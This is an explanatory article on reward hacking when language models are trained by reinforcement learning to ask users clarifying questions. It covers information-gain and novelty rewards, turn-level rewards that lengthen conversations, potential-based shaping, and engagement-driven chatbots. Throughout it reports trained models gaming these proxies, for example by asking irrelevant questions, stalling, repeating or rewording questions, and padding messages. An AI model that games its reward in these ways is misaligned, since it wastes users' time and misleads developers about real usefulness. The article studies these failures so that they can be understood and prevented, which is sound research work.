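# Reward hacking in question-asking objectives: how models earn reward for novelty or length without eliciting useful information

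## Why models are rewarded for asking questions, and what a useful question is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards. Reward hacking occurs when the program raises its reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose, or that harm it. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, to ask users questions, and some reward the model for each question that seems to bring in something new. Training software can only measure a stand-in for usefulness, such as the number of turns in a conversation, the novelty of a question, or the effect of a reply on the model's predictions. A model can raise any of these measures by asking questions that do not help the user.

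### Why assistants guess

People leave details out of their requests. In an example from *InfoPO* by Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a user types "book me a flight next week" without giving the exact dates, the departure airport or the budget. Facts like these, which the model lacks and can learn only by asking, are hidden information. Models can ask for them, but they mostly make assumptions instead.

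In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial assistant, removed words that stated the goal or the details, and measured how often seven models asked a question before answering. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate in any condition, 10.8%, when both the goal and the details were removed. When only the goal was vague, it asked 1.6% of the time. The models tested are not the newest, but the larger ones had no consistent advantage over the smaller ones.

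Models perform worse when a task's goal or rules are vague or missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 computer tasks in complete and incomplete versions. When the goal was vague or missing, the task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. When the rules were vague or missing, the models finished almost as many tasks, but the share of runs that followed the rules fell by 73 points. Nobody answered the models' questions in this experiment, so it measures how much the missing information hurt performance, not how much asking would help.

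A common explanation for why models guess instead of asking is the way developers train them on human preferences. People compare two candidate replies, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters who see only the next reply prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question that would help only later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, make the same argument about rewards for single replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the idea by having simulated users answer the clarifying question and see the model's next reply before a preference was recorded. Models trained on these labels did 4 to 5% better on F1, a measure of how well their answers matched the ones users wanted, than models trained on the usual labels. The models were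 small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and the users' questions were short and factual, so applying the result to commercial assistants is an inference.

The inference is fairly good, because models already seem able to ask. In the 2026 benchmark, when an added instruction encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, went from asking on 2% of the vaguest requests to asking on 47%. But it also asked on 43% of requests that were already complete. Asking when the request is clear, or when the answer would change nothing, is called over-asking. Telling a model to ask more does not teach it when to ask, which is the reason to try training.

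### The training loop

In the example used for most of what follows, a user wants to book a flight. The date is one of four equally likely options, and the departure airport is one of two. The user also has a favourite colour, one of sixteen, which doesn't affect the trip. The model is given the options but not told which ones are right, so a guess at the booking has a 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of being correct.

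Training on this task goes as follows.

1. The developer starts from a full description of what the user wants and deletes part of it. The model sees only "Book me a flight".
2. The model either asks a question or goes ahead and books. In this setting it goes by the name of policy: a rule for choosing the next message.
3. If it asks, a user simulator replies. This is a second language model that plays the user and holds the hidden information (and may give away too much of it). The model's message and the reply make up one turn, and the conversation can run for several turns up to a limit.
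4. The model commits to a final action, here a booking.
5. A program computes the reward. An outcome reward depends on the final result, such as whether the booking is right. A question-asking reward depends on the questions or on what came back.
6. A learning algorithm adjusts the model so that the messages in well-rewarded conversations become more likely.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, built a loop of this kind around professional writing tasks. They hid the recommended procedure and the required format, and allowed the model five questions. For each question, the simulator listed the hidden sentences it would use in its answer, and the question earned 1 if it listed any and 0 otherwise. A separate model then wrote the document. The documents satisfied 65% of a checklist on average when the trained model asked the questions,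 compared with 50% before training. So rewarding a model for its questions can improve the resulting documents, at least with a cooperative simulator.

For the last step of the loop, many developers use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

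advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a small constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the words of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model keep the model from changing too fast. Huang, Chen and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, for their writing tasks. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average as that estimate.

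Suppose the model makes four attempts at booking the flight. In the first it books straight away, in the second it asks only about the favourite colour, and in the third it asks for the date but guesses the airport. All three bookings are wrong. In the fourth it asks for both the date and the airport and books correctly. If only a correct booking earns reward, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are about −0.58 for each failure and +1.73 for the success. Asking for the date was useful, but training discourages it exactly as much as asking about the colour.

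Kong and colleagues call such cases "honorable failures" because the model drew out the right information and then botched the execution. When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that always guesses would fail all eight attempts in about a third of its groups, because (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.34. Long documents are harder still. Huang and colleagues argue that scoring a long text, typically of more than 500 tokens (the words and word fragments a model writes in), against an incomplete reference gives a sparse and often uninformative signal, especially early on, when the model rarely asks anything useful.

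This is the case for paying for the question itself. It leaves the developer to decide what a good question is worth.

### Information gain and the value of information

The obvious currency is information. Start with the model's belief, a probability distribution over what the hidden information might be. Its entropy measures how uncertain it is:

H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

Here G is the target, the thing the model is trying to find out, and p(g) is the probability of each possibility. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat. Four equally likely dates make 2 bits, two airports 1 bit, and sixteen colours 4 bits. The expected information gain of a question Q is the amount by which its answer A can be expected to lower the entropy:

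I(G; A | Q) = H(G) − E[H(G | Q, A)]

The E stands for an average over possible answers, which is needed because the model must choose the question before it receives the reply. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived a similar measure from Claude Shannon's theory of information and used it to compare experiments. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, take the formula as their ideal for clarifying questions. They cannot compute it because open conversation has far too many possible goals and replies to sum over, so they reward the model for a substitute.

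The average matters because a particular answer can leave the model less certain. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the user wants Monday and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over three other days. The user replies "not Monday", and entropy rises from about 0.6 bits to 1.6. The reply still helped a lot, because it raised the probability of the right day from 1 in 30 to 1 in 3. It would therefore score badly under a reward for lowering entropy but well under a reward for raising the probability of the truth.

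Even a perfectly computed information gain is not a measure of usefulness. Lindley was explicit that his measure suits problems where the aim is knowledge about the world and not a decision. The quantity for decisions is the value of information: the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trace the distinction to the decision theorist Ronald Howard's work of 1966. If a correct booking counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the flight example looks like this:

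| The model learns | Information gain | Chance of a correct booking | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 bits | 1/8 | 0 |
| the airport | 1 bit | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| the date | 2 bits | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| the favourite colour | 4 bits | 1/8 | 0 |

In the four attempts above, the answer that carries the most information is useless for the booking. If we reward each attempt for the bits of information it obtains instead of for its booking, the rewards become 0, 4, 2 and 3. The attempt that asked about the colour and booked the wrong flight then gets the largest advantage, about +1.2, while the attempt that got everything right gets about +0.5.

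An easy fix is to define the target G as the trip alone. The colour then carries no bits, and every bit about date and airport doubles the chance of success. This removes the silliest questions, but it requires the developer to know in advance which facts matter, and facts about the trip can also be useless. Huang and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two flights of the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals a real preference but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline does.

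Counting bits also doesn't account for how the value of one answer depends on the others. The airport answer always carries 1 bit. On its own, it raises the chance of a correct booking by 1/8, but once the model knows the date, it raises the chance by 1/2. A reward per bit would be the same in both cases.

The classical definition of value of information also assumes that the decision-maker makes the best use of every answer. A model in training may ignore an answer, in which case the question has no practical value. If the model misreads the answer, asking can lead to a worse result than not asking.

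Questions also take up the user's time. *RegretBench*, a test from *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), therefore scores the whole conversation. The model earns 1 point for identifying what the user meant, and loses points for the length of its messages and for ineffective questions. A question can sound reasonable and still not help, so a useful question is one whose answer improves what this model goes on to do for this user, by enough to justify the user's time.

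### Reward hacking, formally

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

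A change in behaviour can raise one reward while lowering the other. Suppose the model may ask one question, the first reward is the information gained in bits, and the second is the chance of a correct booking. Asking about the colour instead of the date raises the first reward from 2 bits to 4 and lowers the second from 1/2 to 1/8.

The pair of rewards is still hackable after the colour is removed. Asking nothing, asking for the airport, asking for the date and asking for both yield 0, 1, 2 and 3 bits, with success rates of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so both rewards rank these four policies in the same order. But a policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to ask both questions or none averages 1.5 bits and books correctly 9 times in 16. Always asking for the date earns more bits than this policy but succeeds less often.

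Skalse and colleagues prove that such conflicts extend beyond this example. In the finite environments they study, if all stationary policies are allowed (those that choose by the current state alone, possibly at random), two rewards can avoid every such conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a stand-in reward that is safe under any amount of training seems unlikely.

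The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict. Meeting it shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. The definition also counts behaviour that scores very well on the true reward and poorly on the stand-in, even though training on the stand-in is unlikely to produce such behaviour.

Later work has narrowed the definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it relative to a base policy, which is the model's behaviour before this round of training. The stand-in reward must first be correlated with the true reward in the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the stand-in earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator rewards high average speed, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic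 moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the original. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), applies the same central idea to language models, where training shifts probability towards outputs that score well on the stand-in but are worse by the true objective.

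The choice of definition matters in practice for question-asking. Suppose the base model usually guesses and sometimes asks for the date. Training on bits, with one question allowed, produces a model that always asks about the colour and succeeds 1 time in 8, which is worse than before and counts as hacking under both definitions. With three questions allowed, the same training produces a model that asks everything and always books correctly. If we deduct 0.1 per question for the user's time, this model is worth 0.7, while one that asked only for the date and airport would be worth 0.8. This meets the 2022 definition of a hackable pair, but it is not hacking under the 2024 definition, because 0.7 is far above where the model started. Unnecessary questions like the one about colour are a large part of the problem with question-asking rewards, so the broad sense of hacking, raising the measured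 reward in ways that do not serve its purpose, is more practical here.

Question-asking rewards measure one or more of these quantities:

- the number of questions or turns
- the difference between a question and earlier ones
- the hidden facts that a reply reveals, as in the writing tasks of Huang and colleagues
- the rise in the probability of the user's true goal, according to a model that serves as scorer, as in the work of Deng and colleagues
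- the effect of a reply on the probability of the model's next action, as in *InfoPO*
- the model's confidence in its belief or its answer
- the approval of a judge, usually another language model, which Wu and colleagues include as one term among several
- the difference in the final result between asking and carrying on without the question, as in *CLEAT*

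## Rewards paid at every turn, and why conversations grow longer

Training that rewards a model at every turn for how much information it has can lengthen conversations, even when the developer never rewards length.

Suppose a tutor teaches two kinds of student, one that learns best from stories and one that learns best from hands-on exercises. The tutor starts with a belief of 0.5 in each type. The student's first reply raises the belief in the true type to 0.9, where it stays. An obvious reward is the belief in the true type minus 0.5, the score of a blind guess. The tutor receives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after the first reply and another 0.4 on every later turn, although it learns nothing more. A differential reward is the change in belief since the previous turn, so the tutor receives 0.4 once and then nothing.

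| Length of the conversation | Total reward for the level of belief | Total reward for the change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 turns | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 turns | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Reinforcement learning often applies a discount, γ, which shrinks a reward for each turn it is delayed. This only partly discourages stalling. With γ = 0.95, ten turns of the level reward are still worth about 3.2. Suppose the tutor also earns a reward R for a good lesson when the conversation ends. One more turn of small talk adds 0.4 and shrinks R by 5%, so stalling raises the total reward unless R is above 8, twenty times the reward for a single turn.

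The level reward encourages early learning when the length of the conversation is fixed. If every conversation lasts exactly ten turns, a tutor that learns the student's type at the first turn receives a total of 4.0, and one that learns it at the last turn receives 0.4. The undiscounted differential reward gives both the same total. The level reward becomes a problem only when the model can influence how long the conversation lasts. A chat assistant usually can, since it chooses between finishing the job and asking another question.

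### A simulated teacher and student

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, tried both kinds of reward on a teaching task much like this one. Training used four language models. The policy played the teacher, and a frozen model played a student with a preferred way of learning. A reward model scored the whole conversation at the end. After each student reply, a frozen classifier estimated the probability of each student type from the conversation so far, and the extra reward for that turn was computed from those probabilities. Conversations could run to ten turns, and the discount factor was 0.95.

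The researchers compared six versions of the extra reward. In the formulas below, which omit the discount, b_t is the classifier's belief before the turn, b_(t+1) is its belief afterwards, u* is the student's true type, |U| is the number of types, and H is entropy.

| Reward | Payment for one turn |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | b_(t+1)(u*) − 1/\|U\| |
| Differential accuracy | b_(t+1)(u*) − b_t(u*) |
| Differential log accuracy | log b_(t+1)(u*) − log b_t(u*) |
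| Entropy | log \|U\| − H(b_(t+1)) |
| Differential entropy | H(b_t) − H(b_(t+1)) |
| Information gain | KL(b_(t+1) ‖ b_t) |

Accuracy is the level reward from the tutor example. The logarithm in the third row makes the reward sensitive to ratios. If the classifier's belief in the true type falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the model loses 0.45 under differential accuracy but 2.3 under the log version, which therefore penalizes badly misleading the classifier much more. The two entropy rewards ignore the true type and depend only on the classifier's confidence, so the model can earn reward even when the classifier is confident in the wrong type.

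The last row uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Like a differential reward, it compares two successive beliefs, but it is never negative. If the belief in the true type swings from 0.5 to 0.9 and back again, the reward is 0.37 nats on the way up and another 0.51 on the way down, even though the classifier ends where it began. If the classifier updated its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, the total reward per conversation could not average more than the initial uncertainty, which is 0.69 nats for two equally likely types, but language models are not guaranteed to update this way.

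In the experiment, the accuracy reward made conversations longer, but the differential accuracy rewards did not. Wan and colleagues call this lengthening reward hacking. They also had Gemini, Google's language model, compare pairs of conversations and judge which better suited the student's preference and, separately, which was of higher quality. The baseline was a teacher trained with only the end-of-conversation reward.

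| Comparison | Judged on | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against baseline | personalisation | 92.09% |
| Differential log accuracy against baseline | personalisation | 75.95% |
| Differential accuracy against baseline | personalisation | 57.28% |
| Accuracy against baseline | quality | 12.66% |
| Differential log accuracy against accuracy | quality | 86.39% |

The accuracy reward improved personalisation more than either differential reward did, so a developer who checked only personalisation would have chosen it. But in the quality comparison, its conversations lost to the baseline about seven times in eight.

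Length may also have inflated the accuracy reward's score for personalisation. A longer conversation gives the teacher more chances to mention the student's preference, so a judge looking for signs of adaptation will find more of them. Comparing conversations cut to equal length could test this guess.

The baseline was also easy to beat. Wan and colleagues report on their project page that when the end-of-conversation reward did not depend on the student's type, the baseline learned a merged teaching style, "role-playing video", that scored well but matched none of the real preferences. The student and the judge were both language models. The win rates measure how Gemini judged the conversations and don't show whether a real student would have learned more from them.

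A second task gives firmer evidence that rewarding a model for gaining knowledge can help. The model played a health adviser that had to question a simulated user and then recommend an exercise strategy. The user's profile determined which strategy was right, so scoring needed no judge. The success rate was 54% after supervised training on example conversations, 68.5% after reinforcement learning on the final result alone, and 87.5% for the best version with a reward at each turn. The researchers think the baseline memorised links between superficial details and strategies, while the other models learned to ask questions that distinguished between users. Even if that explanation is wrong, better recommendations benefit users, at least if real users answer as the simulated ones did.

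### Potential-based shaping

Differential rewards rest on a theory much older than chat assistants. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, investigated which extra rewards a developer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. Their recipe assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays for each step from s to the next state s′ the amount

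F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential can be any function of the state. They also proved that any other kind of reward for moving between states may make a worse policy look best, unless the developer knows more about the environment. The method is called potential-based reward shaping. Grześ (2017) recalls in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that before it existed, agents often learned to return repeatedly to a place that gave a bonus, because they lost nothing by leaving. Potential-based shaping subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves.

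In a conversation the state includes facts the model cannot see, so the potential has to be a function of the model's belief. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) made this extension for planning in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. It suggested several potentials, including the certainty of the belief. The method was tested on a standard puzzle in which an agent on a grid checks rocks of unknown quality. The agent earns 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. An agent that looked only a few steps ahead tended to take the certain 10 points and leave, much as a language model might book a flight without asking for the date. With a potential that favored knowledge of the rocks over the exit, the agent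 stayed on the grid and earned far more of the original reward.

To see why shaping does not pay for delay, add up the payments over a conversation of N turns, in which the belief moves from b₀ to b_N:

[γΦ(b₁) − Φ(b₀)] + γ[γΦ(b₂) − Φ(b₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(b_N) − Φ(b_(N−1))]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(b₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(b₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every belief between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

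total = γᴺΦ(b_N) − Φ(b₀)

If rewards are not discounted and the potential is the belief in the true type, the tutor's total reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, as in the first table. The total depends only on the first and last beliefs, so a tutor gains nothing by letting the belief fall and then raising it again.

With a discount in the formula, length matters a little, and the direction depends on the sign of the potential. If the potential is a belief, which is positive, multiplying it by γᴺ makes it smaller, and the tutor's total falls from about 0.36 for one turn to 0.04 for ten. The logarithm of a belief is negative, so γᴺ moves it closer to zero and the total rises from 0.59 to 0.63. This increase is tiny, and a small penalty per turn would cancel it.

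### Does shaping really leave the best policy unchanged?

The proof of invariance depends on what happens at the end of the task. Of the two terms left in the total, Φ(b₀) doesn't affect which behavior is best, because the starting belief is the same whatever the model does. The other term, γᴺΦ(b_N), depends on the final belief b_N, which the model's choices determine. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the factor γᴺ shrinks this term to zero. In a ten-turn conversation with γ = 0.95, the term is still about 60% of Φ(b_N).

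Grześ gives a small counterexample. An agent can finish in one of two end states. The first earns no real reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The second is better, but with shaping the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and prefers the first whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or roughly 0.1, as it almost always is in practice.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The total is then −Φ(b₀) for every policy, and the guarantee holds. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) states the same requirement. It also applies when the training software cuts a conversation off at a turn limit, since the cut-off makes that state an end state. The state keeps its ordinary potential in any conversation that continues past it.

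A similar-looking remedy, giving no shaping reward on the last step, fails. Grześ proposed it and later showed that it only moves the problem one step back, to the states just before the end. The mistake is easy to make with chat assistants, because rewarding each question and adding nothing for the final answer seems to separate the two cleanly. The model still keeps all the reward it collected for its questions.

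In the flight example, let the potential be the number of bits the model has learned about the user, and subtract 0.1 per question as before. Without shaping, a model that asks for the date and the airport earns 0.8, and one that also asks about the colour earns 0.7. If the first model keeps the shaping reward for its 3 bits and the second for its 7, the totals are 3.8 and 7.7, so the pointless question increases the reward. The developer would have to scale the shaping reward below 0.025 per bit before the colour question lowered the total. With a final potential of zero, the booking step subtracts 3 from the first model's reward and 7 from the second's, which returns the totals to 0.8 and 0.7.

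The theory does offer a repair, but its drawback is most serious for a common way of training language models. If shaping adds the same −Φ(b₀) to every attempt, it drops out of the comparison with the group's average that GRPO, in its basic form, relies on. Among the four booking attempts in the previous section, the one that asked for the date would still fare no better than the one that asked about the colour, which is the problem the extra reward was supposed to fix. Suppose instead that the potential counts only bits about the trip and the models keep that reward at the end, which gives up the theory's guarantee. The four totals are then 0, 0, 2 and 4, and the attempt that asked for the date gets an advantage of about +0.3.

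Other algorithms can still benefit from shaping in its strict form. Some of them judge an action by its immediate reward plus a learned estimate of later rewards. That estimate is poor early in training, so a reward right after a good question helps the algorithm judge the question before it has learned the value of the final result. Müller and Kudenko find that the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the size of the task's own rewards.

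Whether the final potential should be zero also depends on whether the interaction actually ends there. An agent that plans three steps ahead keeps acting after the third, so a potential at that point can stand in for later rewards it has not yet considered. Grześ notes that planning needs a non-zero final potential, and that later work by Eck and others proves invariance in planning only as the horizon approaches infinity. A developer who cuts training conversations at ten turns but expects real ones to continue could make a similar case for rewarding the knowledge reached by turn ten. That case is weaker if the model has already finished the task, such as booking a flight, because it then has little further use for the knowledge.

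Wan and colleagues' differential rewards are useful, but they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the software applies them as written to every turn, including the last. Their sum is then the classifier's final belief minus its first one. The project page presents these rewards as leaving the best policy unchanged and only making it easier to learn. But where the end-of-conversation reward does not depend on the student's type, a teacher that ignores the student's preference can be optimal, and strict shaping would leave it optimal. The gains in personalisation therefore probably came partly from the reward for final knowledge, which changed the teacher's objective. The change was an improvement in that classroom because the original reward was incomplete, and preserving its best policy would have kept that flaw.

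Developers can also start with a reward that lacks the potential form and convert it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) does this for intrinsic motivation, which means rewards for exploring or learning rather than for the task itself. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up its training. A conversation has far more states than a grid, and the difficulty with group comparisons would remain.

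### When length is the goal

Some developers want longer conversations. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, treats a long conversation as a sign that the user is enjoying it. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the app's logs. In its simplest form, the reward model predicts whether the user will send another message after a given reply. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model tuned on novels, wrote four replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning.

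With 12 million training examples, selection alone raised the average number of messages a user sent per session by 51%, compared with the same chatbot without selection. Choosing among eight candidate replies instead of four added about 7% more. Reinforcement learning, which the researchers describe as the next step, could lengthen conversations much more, because it changes which replies the chatbot generates instead of only choosing among them.

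A thirty-day test with new users compared three versions of the reward model: one predicted that the conversation would continue, one that the user would not press the button asking for a different reply, and one that both would happen. The table gives the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model. Retention is the share of users still active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
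|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Selecting for replies that users accepted hardly lengthened conversations, yet the gain in retention was twice as large. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the measure companies ultimately want to raise, and conversation length was a poor guide even to that. Retention is also an imperfect measure of users' interests, because people return to things they would rather give up.

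There is a reasonable case for rewarding length in entertainment, since users may want a long chat, but it does not apply to an assistant with a task to complete. Someone booking a flight is better off getting the same booking in three turns than in ten, yet a reward for continued conversation scores the ten-turn conversation higher.

Follow-up questions are an obvious way to earn such a reward, because a question invites a reply. Irvine and colleagues did not count questions, so we don't know whether their selection favoured them. But they labelled a chatbot's reply a success whenever the user wrote back. "Which day do you want to fly?" and "Anything else on your mind?" count equally if the user answers both, even if the chatbot then ignores the answers. Conversations grew longer still under a stricter label that required two further messages from the user, but requiring four or eight brought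 no further gain.

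## Rewards for new questions: rewording, changes of subject and repeated answers

When a model is rewarded for continuing the conversation, it earns as much for repeating a question as for asking a new one, as long as the user answers both. Rewarding only questions that differ from earlier ones addresses this, but it requires a measure of difference, and a question can differ from every earlier one without helping the user.

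### Measuring novelty

The novelty measure that takes the least compute is the share of a question's words that did not appear in earlier questions. It can also use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, instead of single words.

Embeddings allow a comparison closer to meaning. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, and sentences with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which rewards a model for varied rewrites of the same text, converts the cosine into a distance between 0 and 1:

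distance = (1 − cosine) / 2

A developer can also ask a model for a verdict on whether two questions mean the same thing.

Suppose a booking assistant has asked "When do you want to fly?" and the user has answered. The table gives scores for three possible follow-ups. The word scores are real counts, the embedding distances are invented for illustration, and the last column depends on the user's reply rather than the question.

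| Follow-up | Share of new words | Embedding distance (illustrative) | Same meaning as the first question? | Does the reply add a fact the booking needs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What date suits you for travel?" | 5 of 6 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| "What is your favourite colour?" | 5 of 5 | 0.40 | no | no |
| "Which airport do you want to fly from?" | 3 of 8 | 0.15 | no | yes |

A measure based on shared words scores the reworded question as new and ranks the airport question, the only useful one, last because it repeats the phrase "do you want to fly". Embeddings identify the rewording as a repeat, but they may rank the colour question above the airport question, because the airport question is about the same flight as the original and so lies close to it. Judging whether two questions have the same meaning also rules out the rewording, but it doesn't separate the colour question from the airport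 question. Only checking the reply identifies the airport question as the useful one.

### Early rewards for variety

Chatbots of the mid-2010s often got stuck in loops. Two copies of one could exchange "See you later" indefinitely. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to prevent this by having two copies of a model, first trained on film subtitles, talk to each other and learn from a mixture of three rewards. One reward discouraged similarity between consecutive turns by the same speaker:

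r = −log cos(h_i, h_(i+1))

Here h_i is the network's vector for the speaker's turn i. A turn identical to the last one earns 0, a cosine of 0.5 earns about 0.7, and a cosine of 0.01 earns 4.6. The reward has no upper limit as the cosine approaches zero, so on its own it is highest for a complete change of subject. A reward for coherence, with half the total weight, counteracted this.

Simulated conversations lasted 4.5 turns on average, up from 3.4 for the version that the training started from. Human judges compared 200 pairs of simulated conversations and preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the earlier version in 12%. The judges' preference is better evidence than the length, because the researchers ended a conversation when a speaker gave a stock dull reply or largely repeated its own last turn, and the rewards discouraged both.

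The model still repeated itself. In one conversation, the two speakers asked each other's name and age over and over, but the penalty did not apply because consecutive turns differed. Li and colleagues blamed the short conversation history that the model considered. They also saw it start less relevant topics, and described a trade-off between staying relevant and avoiding repetition.

The same loophole appeared in a guessing game about pictures. In *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions* (Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019), one model sees a one-line description of a picture and asks ten questions about it. A second model sees the picture and answers. After each answer, the questioner guesses the picture's features, and both models are rewarded for how much the guess improves. This differential reward should give almost nothing for a repeated question,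 but it didn't teach the questioner what to ask instead, and the questioner asked only 6.7 different questions out of ten on average.

The researchers traced the repeats to the questioner's internal state, a vector that hardly changed from one round to the next. They first trained the questioner to lower the cosine between successive states. It learned to flip the vector's direction every round, which satisfied the objective but produced the same questions in alternate rounds. They then rewarded differences in length between successive vectors, and the number of different questions rose to 8.2 out of ten. Questions recurred in alternate rounds about 15% of the time, compared with 22% for models trained on human dialogues alone, without the new term.

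The new questions also helped the questioner guess pictures better, and people rated the conversations as more detailed. Murahari and colleagues had warned that the questioner could meet the objective with varied questions that had nothing to do with the picture, but on their measure relevance fell only slightly. The game made it easier to keep questions useful, because the answer to almost any sensible question about a picture reveals something about it, and the questioner was still rewarded for guessing. The researchers also suspected that tricks such as repeating every other question were too specific for their models to learn easily, but that is less reassuring for today's much more capable models.

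### Rewards for question words and long replies

Other researchers rewarded the form of a question directly. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, gave chatbots a reward of 0.5 for using a question word such as "what" or "where" and another 0.5 for a question mark. Further rewards depended on the number of words in the user's reply, the length of the conversation and signs of enjoyment such as laughter. The chatbots learned from about 14,000 stored exchanges with people, and new users then talked to and rated them.

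With a standard learning algorithm, the chatbot asked a question at every turn and filled every message to the 30-token limit. It produced sentences such as "where did you say to me?" The reward only partly explains this. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, explains that a model which learns only from stored conversations tends to overestimate the value of replies that the data don't contain.

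A penalty for drifting away from an ordinary language model, much like the one in GRPO, made a large difference. With this penalty, a chatbot trained on the question reward alone got the second-highest total rating among eight chatbots, each trained on a different reward. The margins of error were too wide to settle the exact order, but the question reward clearly did not have to produce nonsense. The penalty keeps questions fluent, but they can still be pointless.

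Rewarding chatbots for long user replies also worked poorly. In a comparison of learning methods, the chatbot that drew the most words from users was not the one users rated highest. A chatbot trained specifically to draw out words did not draw the most from new users, which Jaques and colleagues attributed to the small amount of data.

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), an overlapping team, ran a cleaner comparison in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*. They rewarded messages that contained both a question word and a question mark, using two learning methods. One adjusted the choice of each word, and the other also adjusted a plan for the whole message.

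| Learning method | Total rating by users (out of 28) | Rating for diversity (out of 7) | Length of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 9.80 | 2.45 | 12.98 |
| Whole message | 14.14 | 4.47 | 11.68 |

The word-by-word model learned to ask a single question repeatedly. It earned more of the question reward than the whole-message model, but users gave it the lowest total rating of the ten models in the study, which covered five rewards and both methods, and gave the whole-message model the highest. The word-by-word model also had the longest chats, and the researchers treated chat length as a sign of engagement.

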